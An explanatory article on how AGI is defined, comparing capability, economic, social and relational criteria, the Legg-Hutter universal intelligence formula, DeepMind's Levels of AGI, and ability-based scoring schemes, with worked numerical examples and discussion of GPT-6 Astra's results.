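# Definitions of AGI: Capability, Economic, Social and Relational Criteria

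## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability rather than skill at one kind of task. Most short definitions add a comparison with people. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives the common definition of a hypothetical system that would equal or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build such a system, and forecasters argue about when it will arrive. These companies and forecasters often mean different things by AGI, and the definition they choose can determine whether a system that already exists qualifies.

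OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the line "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Astra is a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate a computer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AI became general when it mastered language, because users could then ask it for an open-ended range of things. On that view, the models of 2023 were already AGI, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and so Astra is too.

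METR uses a stricter definition in its own briefing: AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including projects that take months. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried Astra on some of its own routine tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra's output met 65% of the standards they would hold an employee to, and that on every task they would have sent back or discarded work of this quality from a human. One employer's tasks are a small sample of all office work, and Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because another model, Claude Fable 5.1, already did it well enough. Still, a system that met METR's definition should have done most of the tasks acceptably.

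More testing of Astra would not settle this, because the two definitions measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim met only the definition based on task performance. It did not meet three of the others, and it could not be judged under the economic one without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The sources are from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are dated, but the definitions still measure different things.

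### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher writing about nanotechnology and international security, made the earliest known use of the term in 1997. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are, in the words METR quotes, "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. This definition combines three different criteria (comparison with the brain, reasoning, and usefulness at work).

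Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the term was coined again around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense" (MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wrote in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he did not love the phrase but preferred it to "strong AI", which implied that other work was "weak" and already had another meaning in philosophy. The book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), used the name for work that explicitly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term.

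AGI contrasts with narrow AI, which is AI for a specific task or family of tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as examples. The distinction is about breadth, not level of performance. Musser's illustration is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

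An early definition by Goertzel, reproduced in the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, focuses on breadth. It describes systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve kinds of problems their builders didn't foresee. It doesn't use humans as a standard of comparison. Most later definitions do, and this causes much of the difficulty in defining AGI.

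### Four kinds of criterion

Definitions of AGI differ first in the sort of fact that would make them true.

A *capability threshold* concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets one that covers a large collection of mental tasks at the level of a well-educated individual and deliberately excludes physical skills and economic effects. An *economic criterion* concerns results at work or in the economy. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on one, $100 billion in profits, and the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter also suggests an economic criterion.

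In a *social test*, people who interact with a system judge whether it is AGI. The best known is the Turing test, which a machine passes if it pretends to be human well enough to fool a person. A *relational criterion* concerns the relationship between AI and people. Under one such definition, AGI exists once AI systems and their infrastructure could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

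A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others, in any combination. A company could build a model that outperforms every expert but never release it, so the model would earn nothing. Another company could make a fortune from a system with one narrow skill. A chatbot that passes for human through an evening's conversation may be unable to keep the data centre it runs on working.

### Five choices

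News articles often describe AGI as AI that is better than humans at most cognitive tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that a familiar shared term creates an "illusion of consensus" where people hold quite different goals. Anyone who applies the news description to a real system has to make five decisions that it leaves open.

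A definition of AGI first has to settle what to count. *agi (disambiguation)* asks whether "cognitive" covers doing your taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love, and the phrase "most cognitive tasks" doesn't settle this. It also doesn't specify how to count tasks. If translation is one task, a system that can't translate fails one task; if every pair of languages is a task, it fails thousands, so whether it can do "most" tasks can change even when the system doesn't. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw a deeper distinction between definitions that count what AI can do out of the box and those that count what it can learn to do. They favour learning, arguing that a tester can measure speed of adaptation, while a list of everything a system should be able to do never stops growing.

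Nobody can test an AI system on every task, so testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. This sample is often skewed. Hong and colleagues point out that designers tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

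A definition of AGI also has to specify the comparison class, the people against whom the tester measures the system. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human level" has no fixed reference point. The choice of comparison class matters most for specialised work. The average adult cannot read an X-ray or draft a merger agreement, so a system can beat the average adult at thousands of professional tasks while remaining worse than every professional. But if the comparison is with a competent practitioner of each trade, AGI needs a wider range of skills than any person has had, because nobody has mastered all the trades.

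A comparison with humans also depends on small decisions about whose results to count. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. To get a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for each level as the median number of moves among players who completed it, which excludes people who gave up. Astra used fewer moves than that baseline on 96% of levels, a more impressive result than if the baseline had included everyone who tried.

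The words "better" and "most" leave the threshold unspecified. "Most" could mean 51% of tasks or 95%. A score below the threshold may also have little practical value. Hong and colleagues warn that a model that meets 65% of their standards is not 65% of the way to automating the job, because the remaining faults may be the hard ones, and a human still has to find and fix them.

The threshold is especially hard to set for AI because of its *jagged profile*, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Suppose a test covers ten abilities, with 100 as human level, and a system scores 150 on nine of them and 20 on the tenth. Its average is 137, so it would count as AGI under a definition that uses the average but not under one that requires human level at each ability. Real profiles are somewhat similar. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable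 5.2 to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thought the result would have taken people months, but the first version was accurate and joyless, and the model failed to detect this. Mollick defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts on most of the intellectual work a person can do at a computer, and judged that the model "almost" met that bar. Which model leads also depends on the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch's capabilities index but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

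Test conditions are the choice that outsiders most easily miss. They include the tools, memory, time and prompts that a system gets, and the software around it, which testers call a harness. ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations, and the best score rose to 99.9%. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But human players keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so it is odd to deny the same to the machine. A definition such as "AI that solves ARC-AGI-3" therefore has to specify which harness counts.

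Finally, a definition has to settle who decides whether a system has passed. "Better than humans at most cognitive tasks" doesn't specify a judge, so anyone can announce the result. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*). Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion is not false because its author profits from it, but that it is suspect as a public standard, just as a safety rule would be if the firm it governs had written it. The judge can also revise the test. ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. When Astra got one, the foundation declined to call it AGI and began work on harder questions.

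Published definitions usually deal with the tasks, the people and the level. They tend to leave the conditions and the judge open.

| Definition | What it counts | Comparison class | Threshold | Test conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a human can | Humans | As efficiently as a human | Open | Open |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Core mental abilities | Well-educated individuals | Match or exceed | The best tests available at the time | Anyone who runs the tests |
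| METR | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | Experts | The vast majority automated | Open | Open |
| Mollick | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Most human experts | As good, at most tasks | Open | Open |

### Four users and what they need

How much an open entry matters depends on who is using the definition.

A forecaster needs a question that a stranger could resolve on a given date. The wording of that question greatly affects the forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A shared definition would not make forecasters agree, but it would show them that they disagree about the world rather than about what AGI means. The same study found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data,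 still reach very different conclusions.

If a contract ends a licence when AGI arrives, the side that loses money will have its lawyers read every vague word in its favour. For the parties to such a contract, a figure that an auditor can check is more useful than a good theory of intelligence.

A safety team needs a definition of AGI that gives early warning of danger. METR notes that the dangers it associates with AGI, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, could emerge to a lesser degree from systems that fall short of it. The team therefore has to consider systems with uneven abilities, such as one that writes dull prose but can break into computer networks. Sarma and colleagues suggest signals for revising plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

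Lawmakers have to tell companies in advance which systems a rule covers, in words that a court can apply and that will still work after the next few models are released. Existing terms are of little help, because writers often use them interchangeably, as LawAI's review of the field's vocabulary, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, found. A law also expresses a public judgement about what matters, so lawmakers, unlike two firms writing a contract, have to answer objections to the values behind a definition. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that a threshold of economic value favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement.

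So a definition can serve one of these people well and be useless to another. The $100 billion profit figure suits a contract because accountants can verify it, but a safety team relying on it would miss a dangerous model that its developer had never sold. A fixed benchmark score lets a forecaster resolve a question clearly, but if a law had used a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 as its trigger, whether it covered Astra would have depended on the harness. A safety team's best definition may rest on expert judgement about a model that only its developer can examine, which is a reasonable basis for holding back a release but a poor one for a lawsuit.

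## Setting a threshold by tasks and human performance

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, also co-wrote a definition of intelligence that does not mention people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. Most described an individual who pursues some goal and copes with situations that nobody could have fully anticipated. Legg and Hutter condensed this to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

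They then turned the phrase into a formula. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, whether a program or a person pushing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game. It sends the agent observations and rewards (numbers), and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

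- $\pi$ is the agent.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
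- $\Upsilon$ is the final score: multiply the agent's reward in each environment by that environment's weight, and add up the results.

$E$ contains infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally, so each has a weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated rule, a fourth-degree polynomial, fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents that expect simple patterns likewise score higher.

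As a toy example of the formula, suppose there are only three environments: a coin-guessing game, a playground slide that the agent must climb before it gets a reward, and chess. One agent is a chess specialist, and the other is a simple learner that keeps statistics on what has worked. All the numbers are invented, and real environments would need much longer programs.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
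|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin guessing | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.0156, or about 0.05. The learner scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0, or 0.275, about five times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program because Deep Blue could only play chess.

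The formula rewards breadth, but mainly across simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the rest almost completely determines the score. Skill at anything as complicated as running a hospital would barely affect it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

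### Why nobody can use the formula as it stands

Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because that would require knowing that a program is the shortest one for the job. You would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is not a test. They pointed out that if randomness were defined as passing a fixed set of tests, somebody could construct a regular pattern that passed them all. They suggested estimating the score from a sample of environments, and Legg and Veness worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward.

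A deeper problem is that program length depends on the programming language. The formula therefore needs a *reference machine*, a particular universal computer on which to measure program length. Suppose a different machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit, coin guessing 4 and the slide 5. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. The specialist then scores about 0.51 and the learner about 0.07, although neither agent has changed.

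Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. Switching machines can add at most a fixed number of bits to any program. This number is the length of a translator from one machine to the other. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. But a fixed number of bits can matter a great deal. In the toy example, no program's length changed by more than 5 bits, but a 5-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 32.

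Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem has no limit. They imagined an environment with two possible first actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and gave it 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and any that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. By choosing which action is rewarded, they could give even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, a score below 0.001. They also proved that any agent a computer can run scores close to the maximum under some choice of machine, including an agent that does nothing.

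Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. In 2007 Hutter co-wrote the claim that the measure depended on no subjective criteria, but in 2015 he and Leike called it "entirely subjective".

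Even with an agreed reference machine, the formula has no cut-off for AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would fall on the scale. Because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Setting a threshold at human level requires a comparison with human performance.

### Levels of AGI

Legg took that route in a later paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, and drew six principles from them:

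1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Consciousness and human-like thinking are not requirements.
2. Consider both generality (how many tasks it can do) and performance (how well it does them).
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Require the potential to do the tasks, not deployment in the world.
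5. Test on realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to score.
6. Define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The second and sixth principles lead to a grid with one column for narrow systems, one for general systems, and a row for each level of performance.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
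| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

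"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system only with fluent, literate adults. Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people, while Level 2 compares it with skilled ones. A system slightly better than an unskilled translator and one slightly worse than the median professional are both at Level 1, so a model can improve enormously without leaving that level.

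To earn a level, a general system must reach that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it can do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading language models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Emerging AGI overall.

The levels also place rival definitions on one scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that the chatbots of 2023 were already general corresponds to Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Exceptional AGI. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

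Under the fourth principle, even a system that never leaves the laboratory can be AGI. Morris and colleagues argue that laws, ethical objections and safety worries can all delay deployment, and none of these changes what the system is able to do. Testing for potential also lets researchers check for dangerous skills in a closed environment before release. (The paper rates autonomy, meaning how much a system does without people, on a separate scale.)

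The drawback is that potential can be hard to measure. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best results. A definition therefore also has to specify whether testers should use an ordinary user's prompt or an expert's.

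Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks partly because robots lagged behind software. Requiring physical skill would exclude from AGI a system that could do every desk job but couldn't cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is one of the tests that the AI critic Gary Marcus has proposed. They allowed that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks, but the body would then be a means of reaching AGI and not part of the definition.

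The paper's 2025 update renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but its assessment is still dated September 2023 and still covers ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. It is therefore poor evidence about newer models, although Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, wrote in early 2026 that the update still put AI at Emerging and not Competent. Todd's own reasons are more informative. He thought the models of early 2026 were worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, navigating by sight, and dealing with people who were trying to cheat them. Those models came before GPT-6 Astra, so his verdict is also out of date as a description of the best systems.

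The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the simpler, three-stage scale that Legg now uses. *Minimal AGI* is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. *Full AGI* covers the whole range of human cognition, including tasks such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The third stage, artificial superintelligence, goes beyond that range.

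Minimal AGI sounds like Competent AGI but has a lower bar in one respect, because a system can fail at specialised work, such as drafting a merger agreement, and still qualify. To qualify as Competent AGI, a system must match the median lawyer who does such work if the task is on the list. Full AGI requires more than any one person can do.

### One set of scores, nine verdicts

Morris and colleagues did not publish a list of tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. Their definition requires "most" tasks, but elsewhere they expect the right figure to be very high, though probably not 100%, since people aren't consistently good at everything either. A system that passes a small majority of the tasks could therefore meet the first standard but not the second.

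Suppose a tester gives a system ten tasks and ranks it against two groups. The scores are invented.

| Task | Percentile among all adults | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a textbook theorem | 99 | 95 |
| Write a short program | 99 | 92 |
| Answer medical questions | 99 | 91 |
| Translate a contract | 99 | 85 |
| Summarise a long report | 97 | 80 |
| Draft a merger agreement | 99 | 60 |
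| Plan a literature course | 96 | 55 |
| Design a chart | 80 | 40 |
| Run a three-month project | 45 | 15 |
| Keep track of a client's wishes for a year | 20 | 10 |

The system reaches the median of all adults on eight tasks and the median of skilled adults on seven. It reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on three. Whether the system is AGI depends on which standard the definition uses and how many tasks it requires.

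| Standard | Tasks passed | More than half required | 75% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all adults | 80% | AGI | AGI | Not AGI |
| Median of skilled adults | 70% | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| 90th percentile of skilled adults | 30% | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |

Two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. Someone who wanted to call it AGI could do so by choosing a threshold from the top left of the table.

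The percentiles also depend on which tools the humans can use. A reader of Todd's essay objected that an expert with mathematical software can do far more than the same expert with pencil and paper, who can do more than an expert with neither. Morris and colleagues leave the question open but sensibly suggest comparing the machine with what people would otherwise use. For a self-driving car, that is a human driver with modern safety aids.

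So far every task has counted equally. Suppose instead that running projects and keeping track of clients take up half the working time in a real office, and the other eight tasks share the rest equally, so that each has a weight of one sixteenth. The system still passes seven tasks when measured against skilled adults, but those seven now make up only 44% of the work, so it fails even the most lenient requirement in that row.

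### Whether generality depends on the choice of tasks

Weights like these form a distribution over tasks, specifying how likely each task is to come up. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that a system can be general only relative to some distribution. To meet the breadth requirement in his definition of AGI, a system must have at least a set probability, such as 90%, of reaching a set score on a task drawn at random from the distribution.

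The proof uses any system that does better at one task than at another, with the pass mark set between its two scores. The system passes if the distribution contains only the task it does well, and fails if it contains only the other. Nobody would call a one-task test a test of generality, so this proof alone shows little about real disputes. The office example is more worrying because both ways of weighting the ten tasks are reasonable.

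Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can overturn a verdict of AGI, but his proof does not show this. In the proof, he adds a task that the system fails and gives it a weight larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows 10% failures, this task makes up more than 10% of the test. A system that passes 98% of the original tasks would stay above the 90% line until the new task made up about 8% of the test. As with any exam, a tiny change can overturn the result only if the system is already at the pass mark.

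Requiring success under every possible distribution would set a standard that people also fail, because one of those distributions contains only the system's worst task, and the system would therefore have to pass every task on the list. Legg and Hutter tried to choose the weights by a general principle, but their principle leaves the choice open because the weights depend on which reference machine is used.

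Somebody therefore has to choose the tasks, and critics can fairly call this a value judgment. Legg and Hutter had already observed that the mix of problems in human intelligence tests reflects the designers' culture, values and theories. In their fifth principle, Morris and colleagues openly call for tasks that people value, whether economically, socially or artistically. A test with forty programming tasks and two about comforting a grieving friend reflects a view about what matters, and so does a test with the numbers reversed. Comparing the system with humans still involves a value judgment. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls human-level definitions intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify, yet defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, a choice of human that favours the work scientists do.

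A threshold can be useful even though people chose it by convention. A driving test covers a few manoeuvres on local roads, and another country's test covers different ones, but a pass is still some evidence of the driver's ability. Once the designers have fixed the tasks, weights and pass mark, whether a system passes is a matter of fact. Majumdar accepts this, but he objects to claims that leave out the tasks, the distribution, the measure of performance or the resources the system may use. He calls such claims undefined rather than false.

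Some conventions are also better justified than others. Todd grants that the line for AGI is ultimately arbitrary but thinks human level is a natural place to draw it. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce. If that is the reason for having a threshold, "more than half of tasks" is too low. A system that needs a person to finish the job is still a tool, so the required share should be close to 100% and the list of tasks should include the long projects that combine a job's separate tasks.

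Public claims of AGI rarely come with this much detail. After OpenAI released Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Other people could have checked a claim that Astra matched the median skilled adult on 90% of a published list of tasks, with both using the same tools.

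## Scoring mental abilities and the ability to learn

*A Definition of AGI* comes close to providing such a list. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote it in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, who studies human intelligence tests. Under their definition, an AGI must at least equal the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The comparison is with one adult, not the combined knowledge of all educated adults, so a system can pass without knowing how to draft a merger agreement. Passing also would not show that it could do any particular job.

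### Ten abilities, ten points each

Psychologists have spent more than a century giving people batteries of mental tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises their findings into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering the gist of a story, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme.

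Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a maximum of 10 points. They defined AGI as a total score of 100. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of what a tester checks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding connected text | 6 | 10 |
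| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a short text exactly after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing many ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from an object | 0 | 4 |
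| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal, comparing two items | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Weighting the abilities equally is a choice to favour breadth, and it makes keeping a beat and recognising speech count as much as all of reasoning.

The standard is also harder to meet than "well-educated adult" suggests. General knowledge has five parts worth 2 points each, and the sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Most graduates could answer some of these, but probably few could answer all, so few people would score 100.

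The definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system on them by hand, using the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't train a model on the exact questions, and the definition remains usable when a particular benchmark stops being useful. However, two testers can pick different questions and get different totals, so a contract that used the score would have to name the tester.

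GPT-5 scored 43 points short of AGI, and the three kinds of memory account for 22 of those points. It scored zero for storage. A language model's training ends before its release, and conversations do not change the model, so by itself it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers can add software that saves notes and feeds them back in. A tester who allows this is testing the model and the software together, and may well get a different score.

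GPT-5's score of 57 does not apply to the models of late 2026, but much of what those models have achieved since would not raise it. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, which would add nothing on this scale because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. A new total would depend mainly on memory, vision, hearing and speed. The same review noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions that researchers have proposed for general intelligence.

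### How the averaging rule changes the total

Adding up points allows a strength in one ability to make up for a failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential, such as memory. People's abilities depend on each other (reasoning needs working memory, for example), and the weakest part of a machine often limits the whole. Fourati therefore proposes stricter ways of averaging, which all come from one formula, the generalised mean:

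$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

- $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores for the $n$ abilities, as fractions of full marks.
- $p$ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The lower it is, the less a strength helps.
- $M_p$ is the overall score.

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. At $p = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean takes its place: multiply the $n$ scores together and take the $n$th root. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. A system with only two abilities, at 90% and 10%, gets very different results:

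| Rule | $p$ | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 30% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 18% |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 10% |

Fourati reports that GPT-5 scores 58% under the ordinary average, 16% under the geometric mean and about 0% under the harmonic mean. (The 58% apparently comes from the first version of *A Definition of AGI*. The table above adds up to 57.)

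The 16% is odd. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, and anything multiplied by zero is zero, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, one millionth. With the scores in the table above, the other nine abilities multiply to

$$0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \approx 0.00726$$

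Multiplying by one millionth gives 0.00000000726, and the tenth root of that is 0.15, or 15%. (Fourati's extra point explains the difference from 16%.) A different tiny number gives a different answer:

| Number that replaces the zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 39% |
| One thousandth | 31% |
| One millionth (Fourati's choice) | 15% |
| One billionth | 8% |
| Zero stays zero | 0% |

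The 16% mostly reflects a constant that Fourati added to keep the result from falling to zero. The figure also depends on writing the scores as fractions. The paper describes scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale the same constant would give about 10%. Fourati suggests treating the constant as the smallest competence a test could detect, but a tester who awards whole points out of ten can't detect a millionth of full marks. A hundredth would be more realistic, and that gives 39%.

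Fourati's preferred score is an average over every $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. This average depends less on the constant, but replacing the zero with one hundredth would still raise GPT-5 to about 36%. As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Fourati also notes that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning test. These comparisons are very little evidence because they cover only two models and use a different test for each.

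Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average is only 60%, up from 57%, but its stricter geometric mean is 54%, up from 15%. If memory is what stops a system from doing long projects, the increase in the geometric mean is the better guide to how much more useful the system has become.

But people don't always fit the strict rules either. Suppose a deaf professor scores zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else. The ordinary average is 90%. The geometric mean is 25% with Fourati's constant and zero without it, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence. People compensate for a missing ability with other abilities and tools, and an AI system may be able to do so too.

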